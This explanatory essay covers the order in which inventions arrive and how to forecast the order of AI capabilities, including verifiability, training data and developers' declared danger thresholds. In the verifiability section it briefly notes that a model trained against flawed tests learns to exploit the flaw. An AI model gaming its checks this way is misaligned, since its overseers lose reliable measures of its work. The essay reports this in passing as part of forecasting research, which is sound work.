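Technologies are often invented without the scientific theory that seems to be their obvious prerequisite. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, notes that people flew before there was aeronautical engineering and took photographs long before anyone had a theory of the photographic process. Manufacturers also produced specialised metals before there was a science of metallurgy. Forecasters who assume that the theory must come first may therefore predict that an invention will arrive later than it does.

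### How long feasible inventions waited

If prerequisites largely determine the order, people should make most inventions soon after they become feasible. In 2026 the writer Brian Potter tested this with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by asking whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that the answer was mostly no, and concludes that useful technologies tend to arrive quite quickly once they are possible. The aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, which appeared around 1880. Powered flight was therefore feasible by the late 1880s at the earliest, about 15 years before the Wright brothers achieved it.

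With a wait of that length, the dates of the prerequisites largely determine which invention comes first if those dates are far apart. Suppose two inventions each take 15 years on average after becoming feasible. If one becomes feasible a century before the other, it will almost always come first. With a head start of only ten years, it comes first about 74% of the time. The difficulty of the final step therefore affects the order most when several problems become feasible at about the same time.

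The evidence for short waits has two weaknesses. Each earliest feasible date is a judgement made in hindsight with an AI model's help, and it depends on identifying every prerequisite. Overlooking one makes the wait seem too long, while including an unnecessary one makes it seem too short. The list also contains only things that people eventually invented. It would omit, for example, something that has been feasible since 1500 but that nobody has thought of, so the typical wait is longer than the list suggests.

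Even some successful inventions came long after they became possible. The Roots of Progress considers it unsurprising for an invention to follow an enabling technology by a decade or more, or a scientific discovery by two or three decades. It finds the delays of the cotton gin and the flying shuttle, a weaving device, more puzzling than that of the wheeled suitcase, because both promised obvious gains to a major industry.

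### The same order in different societies

If some technologies are prerequisites for others, separate societies should acquire them in similar orders. Anthropologists have looked for such orders with Guttman scaling, a method from sociology. Traits form a perfect Guttman scale if they can be ordered so that any society with a given trait also has every trait before it. For example, if every society with writing has metalworking and every society with metalworking has farming, the inferred order is farming, metalworking, writing.

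Robert Carneiro, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, applied the method in the 1960s and 1970s to hundreds of traits in more than a hundred societies. He concluded, for example, that societies generally had religious practitioners before specialised craftsmen, and craftsmen before laws restricting luxuries. His data remained unpublished until *Carneiro's global dataset of cultural traits in ethnographic and historical societies* (Hrnčíř, Forkel and Gray, 2026) released two versions, one with 127 societies and 354 traits and the other with 74 societies and 618 traits.

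The regular order Carneiro found is less impressive because he chose traits that he expected to accumulate. He left out traits that societies later abandon or that occur irregularly at every level of complexity, such as cremation. Hrnčíř and colleagues also found no detailed rules for coding the traits. Undergraduates apparently collected most of the data, and it is often unclear whether "absent" means that a source reported the trait missing or didn't mention it.

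A later test used archaeological evidence. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Universal Patterns in Cultural Evolution*, scaled 15 traits across 289 prehistoric cases. The order began with pottery, domesticated plants or animals, and permanent settlement. Metal production came eighth, followed by social classes, towns and states, and the list ended with wheeled transport, writing and money. The standard score for such a scale is the coefficient of reproducibility:

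1 − errors / (cases × traits)

The scale scored 0.968, which implies about 140 errors in 4,335 entries. Much of any such score could be reached without a scale, because rare traits are absent nearly everywhere. Guessing the more common answer for each trait would already score 0.709. The scale made about 89% fewer errors than such guessing would.

A scale made from many societies still doesn't prove that the traits developed in the order it gives. Graves, Kobrin and Graves (1969), in *Historical Inferences from Guttman Scales*, compared the method with a discredited one that judged a trait's age by how widely it had spread. Suppose 60% of villages built churches in 1700, and 90%, including all of those with churches, opened schools in 1950. The scale would put schools first, even though the churches were built earlier. Graves and colleagues gathered data on 24 traits and their actual histories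 in 40 Mexican communities, and questioned the inference on both empirical and logical grounds.

Peregrine and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they also followed the traits through time in eight regions, including Mesopotamia, the Nile valley, West Africa and highland Peru. The traits mostly appeared in the expected order. The consistent exception was pottery, which came after domesticated plants or animals in five of the eight regions. In all five, people are thought to have domesticated species independently. The expected order, with pottery first, may therefore hold mainly for societies that borrowed farming from their neighbours.

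Some of the order also comes from arithmetic rather than technology. A settlement usually passes 100 people before 400, and a population reaches one person per square mile before it reaches 25. Among the technologies, some of the order does not reflect strict prerequisites. For example, the Maya were writing centuries before they worked metal, and they had no wheeled transport before the Spanish arrived.

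Traits may change at similar relative rates in different regions, as well as in a similar order. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates in different world regions* (Currie and Mace, 2014) compared sub-Saharan Africa with island Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and found that the relative rates of change were significantly correlated. We would expect this if each trait had its own typical rate, as in the race model. But these traits were features of social organisation and culture, so the result is indirect evidence about inventions.

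### Using up the easy finds

When many problems are available at once, researchers tend to solve the easier ones first. Suppose a field starts with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and at any time each unsolved easy problem is three times as likely to be solved next as each unsolved hard one. At the start, 75% of solutions are to easy problems. After the average time it takes to solve a hard problem, researchers will have solved about 95% of the easy problems and 63% of the hard ones. At that point, only 29% of new solutions will be to easy problems.

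Arbesman found this kind of decline in size in his study of discoveries. His curves have the form e^(−rt), where t is time in years and r is the decay rate.

| Discovery | Stand-in for ease | Decay rate per year | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets, 1802–2008 | diameter | 0.0250 | 0.93 |
| Mammals, 1760–2003 | body weight | 0.0258 | 0.31 |
| Chemical elements, 1669–2006 | inverse of atomic weight | 0.00748 | 0.35 |

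These rates describe size, not the effort a discovery takes, and a mammal that weighs half as much as another is not necessarily twice as hard to find.

The measure is most doubtful for elements, where it is atomic weight. Arbesman's data begin in 1669, so they leave out gold, mercury and lead. People had used all three since antiquity, although they are heavier than about two-thirds of the elements known today. Helium is the second-lightest element, but nobody isolated it on Earth until 1895. Atomic weight is a better guide for elements heavier than uranium, which are so unstable that they occur in nature in traces at most, and physicists have to make them.

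Arbesman also models the number of discoveries a year as scientific output multiplied by ease. If output grows by 2.5% a year while ease falls by 2.5%, the number stays about constant. Biologists have described mammals at a fairly steady rate of about 250 species a decade, and chemists and physicists have found about four elements a decade, even though science has grown enormously. Discoveries can therefore get harder to make while their number per year stays steady. A field can also run out of discoveries completely. Arbesman's example is the major organs of the human body, the last of which, the parathyroid gland, was found in 1880.

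The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for the same decline in technology. They measured research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers, using growth in, for example, crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip. They found that it had fallen substantially in one field after another, so maintaining the same growth rate took more and more researchers.

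The number of scientific papers per author doesn't show this decline. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, cites data showing that it stayed at around two for a century and has recently risen. He doesn't consider this decisive, because scientists have strong incentives to publish and the standard for a publishable discovery can change. A count of papers, like a count of solved problems, also doesn't measure how much each one matters.

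Falling productivity is also weaker evidence than it appears about the order in which problems are solved. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) treats each search as a random draw from a set of possible discoveries, with easier ones more likely to be drawn. Even if all of them are equally easy, returns fall because searchers draw some of the same ones again. With 100 equally likely discoveries, the first 100 draws find about 63, and the next 100 find about 23 more. Researchers can read about earlier discoveries, so they repeat them less often than the model predicts. Still, a fall in discoveries per researcher doesn't show that the remaining ones are harder. For minor planets, the decline in size that Arbesman reports is better evidence of that, since larger ones are easier to see.

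### What directs effort

In the race model, a forecaster needs to know how much effort each problem will receive. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued that inventive effort mostly follows demand. He found, for example, that patents for railway equipment tended to rise and fall after railway investment did. A growing market makes an invention worth more, so more people try to make it.

Demand alone doesn't determine which problem people work on. People wanted to fly and to cure infections for centuries before they could do either. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg pointed out that inventors need something more specific to direct their search, which he called a focusing device. It is often a bottleneck between connected processes. For example, when weavers could work faster, they ran short of yarn, which gave inventors a reason to improve spinning.

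The historian Thomas Hughes described something similar in large systems such as electricity networks. He called a component that holds back a growing system a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of a front line that has fallen behind the rest. Early electricity companies could not send direct current far at a reasonable cost, which limited the area they could serve, so engineers concentrated on transmission.

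These bottlenecks may exist because engineers solved the easier parts of a system first. But they then draw effort away from other problems, including easier ones that aren't holding anything back. Similarly, nobody factored RSA-180 until after the much harder RSA-768, because researchers valued a new record more.

Researchers' habits also affect what they work on. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* examined how scientists connect published facts about compounds, genes and diseases. Scientists made only a small percentage of the possible connections, and made them sooner when the facts were close together in the citation network. Some of the remaining connections may not lead to discoveries, but researchers can also miss an easy discovery because the facts it requires are in papers that few people read together.

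Demand is more useful to a forecaster than bottlenecks or habits, because market size is often known years ahead, while a bottleneck may not be apparent until engineers have solved the problems around it. A forecaster cannot infer much about order from any of the three without also knowing how difficult the problems are, since people who badly want a solution may still have to wait for a prerequisite.

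### The exceptions by explanation

Most of the exceptions described so far have one of three explanations: people put more effort into the harder problem, the easier one lacked a prerequisite, or the measure of difficulty left something out.

| Exception | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel and cobalt after iron | prerequisite | nobody knew that the metals existed |
| Zinc after iron | incomplete measure | zinc boils off in an ordinary furnace |
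| Platinum after iron | incomplete measure, effort | it is hard to melt, and few Europeans had seen it |
| Iron without earlier bronze in Africa | incomplete measure, or borrowed knowledge | copper and tin ores were scarcer than iron ore |
| Aluminium before titanium | incomplete measure | small impurities make titanium brittle |
| Oxygen before methane | effort, luck | liquid ethylene could cool both |
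| Argon after nitrogen | prerequisite | nobody had discovered argon |
| Fluorine after nitrogen | incomplete measure, prerequisite | it attacks most equipment and was isolated late |
| RSA-768 before RSA-180 | effort | researchers wanted a record |
| Go-moku before checkers | incomplete measure | threats remove most of the search |
| Poker before Angry Birds | effort | no leading laboratory made Angry Birds a major target |
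| Putnam problems before laundry | incomplete measure, prerequisite | text was plentiful and robot data scarce |
| Navier-Stokes before obscure Erdős problems | effort | OpenAI spent far more on it |

That the measure of difficulty left something out is the easiest of these explanations to invent afterwards, because almost any problem solved late has some feature that looks difficult. The explanation is more convincing if adding that feature to the measure also improves the ranking of the other problems. Counting threats passes this test, since threats also help to explain why Qubic was solved early, but adding melting point to the measure for every metal makes the overall score worse.

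Effort is easier to check because researchers often record how much computing or money they used. The evidence for effort as an explanation is strongest for RSA-768 and RSA-180, where the method was the same and only the amount of work differed. The evidence is weaker for Navier-Stokes, because nobody knows whether the same effort would solve the obscure problems.

Missing prerequisites caused some of the largest delays, and forecasters could have foreseen some of them earlier than others. Faraday knew in 1844 that he needed lower temperatures. But nobody in antiquity could have listed the discovery of nickel as a step towards producing it, because nobody knew the metal existed.

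Luck appears in only one row of the table, which is probably too few. When two problems receive equal effort, one that is four times as hard as the other is still solved first one time in five. A few of the other reversals may therefore have happened by chance, particularly those in which the two solutions came close together in time. A better measure of difficulty would not have predicted reversals that happened by chance.

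## Forecasting the order of AI capabilities

It is easier to explain a reversal afterwards than to forecast one, because a forecaster has to estimate difficulty, effort and prerequisites before anyone has solved either problem. The forecast need not include dates, though. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, points out that a plausible sequence in which tasks become easy to automate could help policymakers even with no dates attached. A forecaster can build up such a sequence one pair at a time:

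1. Name two capabilities, A and B, and fix a test for each, a judge and a deadline.
2. Check whether either is a prerequisite of the other. If so, that settles the order.
3. Compare A and B on several measures of difficulty. For each measure, write down how likely A would be to come first if that measure were the only evidence.
4. Average those probabilities and adjust for effort. In the race model described earlier, doubling the effort on A doubles the odds that it comes first.
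5. Publish the resulting probability.
6. Score it when the first of the two arrives.

The two tests should require a similar degree of success. Epoch AI uses a scale for robots that distinguishes between skills that work in a laboratory, those in pilot schemes and those in full commercial use. One skill could work in the laboratory before another but reach commercial use after it.

A standard way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that capability A will arrive before capability B scores 0.09 if A comes first and 0.49 if B does, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If neither capability has arrived by the deadline, the pair doesn't count. Someone whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time averages 0.21, and it would take more than 80 independent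 pairs to distinguish that reliably from the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50%.

### Training data

Human working time and expert opinion can measure difficulty for any technology, but some measures are specific to AI, such as how much data exists for a model to learn from. The writer Tom Reed, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, says that for most jobs, training text contains writing about the task but no record of the task itself. For example, the internet has plenty of advice on mergers but no record of the steps anyone took to close one. Code is an exception because the finished work is itself text. A forecaster should therefore count records of people doing the task rather than pages that mention it.

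The amount of training data can change quickly if companies decide to collect more. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) report in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents. Startups are building virtual workplaces, with an email inbox and a web browser, where AI systems can practise office work.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from a task makes AI better at the tasks it already does and able to do new ones. Even if AI eventually automates every task, the share left to people falls only as a power law over time. If that share were proportional to 1/t, for example, each halving would take twice as long as the one before, so the last tasks would be automated at longer and longer intervals. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet checked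 it against a record of automation.

### Verifiability

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check an attempted solution. It matters because developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law" in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

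Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training AI: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. These properties are different from being easy to solve. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. A person can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works takes years.

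Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that benchmarks lacking most of the properties that make verification easy struggle to become popular. That leaves almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so the record cannot show that verifiable tasks are solved sooner.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures. Three of them, concentrated in programming and mathematics, rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) as among other models. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. However, a computer can also score the one measure that showed no acceleration, WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to write working machine-learning code.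 Epoch AI offers a possible explanation based on effort, that recent training had not focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for that test.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a weak test of the law, because contest proofs are still fairly checkable, and three former medallists could grade each one independently. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that language models struggled with proofs because their training relied on problems with short answers. An OpenAI model then solved five of the six problems. A researcher at the company, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, called this progress beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* adds that the model failed the hardest problem, so the result did not even show that language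 models had caught up with AlphaProof, Google's specialised system of 2024.

Evidence from ordinary office work poses a broader challenge. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task, most of which have no answer key. The success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% by autumn 2025. So AI does improve at work that only people can grade, but more slowly than in mathematics, with failure rates halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The workers may also have accepted some answers that looked right but would have caused problems later.

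In this study, the time a task took people was a poor predictor of AI success. When a task took people ten times as long, the odds that AI would fail rose by a factor of only about 1.3, compared with about seven at the usual slope in METR's software tasks. In roughly half of the job families, task length made no detectable difference.

Verifiability therefore looks like a fair guide to how fast AI progresses on a task, but a weak guide to which of two easily checked tasks will be solved first. In September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

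### Why verifiability is hard to measure in advance

People can make a task easier to check before training begins. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a program. But writing good checks is slow. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for a well-known coding benchmark and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A model trained against a flawed check learns to exploit the flaw.

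AI systems are starting to take over some of the work of building checkers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that existing checkers passed more than a fifth of the attempts that its own, more careful checker marked as failures. An AI agent asked to design a better checker from scratch reached about 70% of a human expert's quality in 5% of the time. A task that is hard to verify when a forecast is made may therefore be easy to verify a year later.

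The measure can also become circular. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a strong correlation between how accurately models solve a type of task and how accurately they check it. If a forecaster rates a task as verifiable because an AI system can check it, the rating partly reflects AI's existing ability to do the task. Puzzles such as Sudoku are an exception, since checking a solution is inherently easier than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found another exception in searches across many web pages, where the gap between finding an answer and checking it grew as the tasks got harder.

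Some tasks that look impossible to check can be checked. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models on reproducing an AI safety experiment and scored them against 14 requirements. The earliest attempts were so far off that a checker would have had nothing to grade. Later models met more and more of the requirements, years before most attempts succeeded outright. Forecasters who record only success or failure would miss that progress.

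Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have tried to measure in advance what reinforcement learning can teach. Language models rated 17,951 work tasks from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how people can verify the result, how easily software can simulate the setting, and how often feedback arrives. A task's score is

(average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

so an average rating of 7 gives 67. Tasks that need a body score zero. Data entry keyers come top at 76, and 47 occupations tie at the bottom, which means the index cannot rank dishwashers against stonemasons.

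The index differs from older ones on a few jobs, ranking power plant operators high and musicians low. These disagreements could become a useful test, but nobody has scored them yet. One limit of the index is that a low score means only that a task will be hard to improve through reinforcement learning. Other methods may already have made a lot of progress on it. Musicians rank low, for example, but companies were selling AI song generators well before the index appeared.

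### Computing cost and effort

The total time needed for training by trial and error is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the time each takes, but attempts can run in parallel. If a model needs 100,000 attempts of an hour each, a thousand copies can finish in 100 hours. If each attempt means growing a crop, more computing can't shorten the growing season. Wei attributes the much faster progress in the digital world than in the physical one to this difference in the speed of iteration.

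The computing cost of solving a problem is part of its difficulty, and developers' willingness to pay that cost is part of their effort. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. Developers will probably spend the most on problems whose solutions would earn the most money. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives a market for automated programming about nine times as large as the one for automated writing.

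Effort on one task can also improve performance on others. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asks how much training on automatically graded tasks will spill over to other tasks. If the spillover is large, spending on coding would also speed up progress on most other tasks, and differences in effort would have less effect on the order in which tasks are solved. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common inference that AI will become superhuman in every field soon after it automates AI research. That outcome would require a lot of spillover.

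### Extrapolation and first principles

In an essay for Epoch AI in March 2025, Erdil distinguishes two ways of forecasting what AI will do. One is to extrapolate from past performance. The other is to reason from first principles, estimating a task's difficulty from what the brain needs to perform it, how much data exists, and how much it costs to score attempts. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but that first-principles reasoning is much better for tasks it cannot do at all or does very poorly.

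Extrapolation has worked well where a trend existed. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that one would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*).

Erdil's examples of failure involve abilities that AI did not yet have. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human ability in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or longer. Later that decade, when the leading programs learned from labelled examples, a popular book described AI as a way to make prediction cheap. That description, like the three predictions discussed earlier, relied on the assumption that the leading method would stay the same.

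Erdil's own first-principles estimate concerns human-level AI as a whole. By his estimates of the brain's computing power, described earlier, developers already have enough computing power, and for most tasks they also have enough data. He argues that they lack only learning algorithms as good as the brain's. Evolution can have used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find those algorithms, and people have used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰. If the number required is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 factors, giving a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure is probably well above 10% because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

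These numbers are the same for every mental task, so they can't be used to predict which tasks AI will master first. Erdil predicts the order from how much data AI has and how good the brain's own methods are. The evolutionary part of that reasoning can give the wrong order, since robots could run before they could grasp reliably. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil used the brain's estimated computing power to forecast human-level AI in 2029, a date that has not yet arrived.

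### Estimating one technology at a time

A narrower use of first principles is to estimate how hard a particular invention would be. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people debate how capable AI will become but rarely work out how hard it would be to build the things they expect from it, such as molecular machines. It proposes defining one technology concretely, stating assumptions about the AI workers available (how many, how fast, and what equipment they control), and estimating the time or resources the work would take. It identifies only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

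They don't propose ranking technologies, but two estimates made with the same assumptions would produce an order. As evidence that such work can succeed, they cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation is

Δv = u · ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass with and without fuel. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 km/s. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust can reach about 4.5 km/s, the fuelled rocket has to be 12 times as heavy as the empty one. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, it would have to be 270 times as heavy.

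Epoch AI admits that it selected successful examples. The problem of spaceflight also produced a famous failure. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton calculated that escaping the Earth takes about 15,000 calories per gram, ten times the energy in a gram of nitroglycerine, and concluded that a flight to the Moon was basically impossible. His figures were right, but he overlooked that a rocket does not have to carry its fuel all the way. By Tsiolkovsky's equation, even nitroglycerine would in principle provide enough energy for a rocket that weighs 24 times as much at launch as it does after burning its fuel.

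Nobody has compiled a systematic record of such estimates, so we don't know how often they are right. Bickerton's error suggests that one missing consideration can reverse the answer, however exact the arithmetic. When AI can already do part of both tasks, trends are the safer guide. If it can do neither, forecasters may have only first principles to go on, and the probability they give to either task coming first should stay nearer 50%.

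### A worked pair

The February 2026 Epoch AI essay on jobs describes tasks that suit the procedure, because its author had tested AI agents on them and said what would count as success. Task A is to rebuild the interactive website of an economic model with over forty parameters. Task B is to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, with its tables, images and footnotes. An agent succeeds if the author would use the result. Claude Code built a working site for A, but the site gave wrong predictions. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text for B but invented the footnotes.

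Neither task is a prerequisite of the other. A person would need several days for A and about two hours for B, so judging by human time alone, B should be solved first. But B requires operating a screen, and METR had found that time horizons for such work were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming. B is therefore equivalent to 80 to 200 hours of programming, compared with about 24 hours for A if "several days" means three working days.

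The probabilities in the table are illustrative, chosen to show the method.

| Measure | Comparison | Chance that A comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Human time, corrected for the kind of work | A 24 hours, B 80 to 200 hours | 70% |
| Training data | more public code than recordings of desktop work | 75% |
| Verifiability | a program could compare either result with the original | 50% |
| Computing cost | B requires the agent to read the screen again and again | 60% |

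The average is 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. If developers put 1.5 times as much effort into programming as into computer use (also an illustrative figure), the probability rises to 73%, or about 2.6 to 1. The essay predicted the same order, with even odds of success at A by late 2027 and at B by mid-2028.

The answer depends heavily on the correction to human time. Without it, human time might give A only a 15% chance, which lowers the average to 50% and the final probability to 60%. A forecaster who used only uncorrected human time would get 21%, even after the same adjustment for effort. The right correction may also be smaller now than when METR estimated it, because agents have become much better at using computers. If it were only tenfold, B would be equivalent to 20 hours, the tasks would be almost equal in human time, and the final probability would be about 68%.

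If A comes first, the 73% forecast scores 0.07 and the 21% forecast scores 0.62. If B comes first, they score 0.53 and 0.04. When measures disagree this much, publishing each one's probability alongside the average is useful because later results can then show which measure deserved more weight.

### The order of declared safety thresholds

Some AI developers have published tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "High" level of risk in three areas, and the company announces when it starts treating a model as having reached that level.

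| Area | What "High" roughly means | First declared |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | helps a novice to create a known threat | July 2025 |
| Cyber | automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits serious flaws | February 2026 |
| AI research | is worth as much to each OpenAI researcher as a strong mid-career research engineer | apparently not by early October 2026 |

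Anthropic had also acted on biology first. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

None of the three abilities is a strict prerequisite for another. Ranking them by how easily results can be verified would have put cyber first, because an attack either works or fails, then AI research, where some results are quick to measure, and biology last. Only one of the three pairs, cyber before AI research, actually came in that order. Ranking them by training data fits better if the measure is published text, because explaining known biology to a novice depends largely on text. But choosing that measure after seeing the dates is hindsight.

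The biology threshold is also less strict than the cyber threshold. In biology, a model has to help a person, while in cyber it has to automate much of the work itself. If the biology threshold had required a model to run a laboratory without people, models would surely have reached it later. This difference alone may explain why models reached the biology threshold first.

Declarations reflect caution as well as ability. OpenAI made its declarations for biology and cyber as a precaution, without definite proof that the model had reached the level. Nobody can safely test whether a novice with an AI system could produce a weapon, and under a precautionary policy the remaining doubt is enough for a declaration. Difficulty in verifying an ability can therefore lead a developer to declare it earlier, even though it also makes the ability harder to train.

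Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the order is not robust. The company sets early-warning thresholds below the dangerous level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for cyber first, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical and biological weapons later in 2025.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber level, seven months after the "High" level was reached. This sequence is no evidence about the order in which capabilities arrive in different areas, because both levels are for cyber and Critical is by definition the harder one. Comparing areas fairly would require thresholds that demand the same degree of independence in each, and a common rule for how much doubt triggers a declaration that a model has reached a threshold.

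### Preparing without a forecast

Experts ordered the tasks poorly in the 2016 survey, so one can reasonably argue that preparation should not depend on such forecasts at all. Some precautions, such as reporting incidents or backing up critical systems, are useful whichever ability comes first. Narayanan's argument that new technologies spread slowly enough for people to adapt also supports this view. Mertens and colleagues expect broad, gradual gains, at least in text-based work, which would give governments time to build institutions.

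Governments and researchers cannot prepare for everything at once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that reducing uncertainty about AI progress helps decision-makers and helps safety researchers set priorities. The experts they consulted ranked how to use forecasts to guide action among the most important questions in the field.

A simple calculation shows when the order should affect priorities. Suppose a government can build only one of two defences in time for whichever ability arrives first, and the other will be ready before the second ability arrives. If A comes first with probability p, the defence against A is the better choice when

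p × (harm from A) > (1 − p) × (harm from B)

If p is 73% and A and B would do equal harm, the government should start with A. If B would do three times as much harm, the government should start with B, because 0.27 × 3 is 0.81, which is more than 0.73. In that case, it should start with A only if p exceeds 75%. A better forecast is worth paying for only if it could move p across the threshold where the decision changes.

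How soon people can check what AI produces may matter as much as which ability arrives first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that society can automate a task safely only if people can afford to verify the results. Mathematicians can verify a proof without knowing how an AI system found it, but chemists synthesised thalidomide before biologists could check its long-term effects. A planner with limited money might therefore prioritise abilities likely to arrive before there is an affordable way to check their results.
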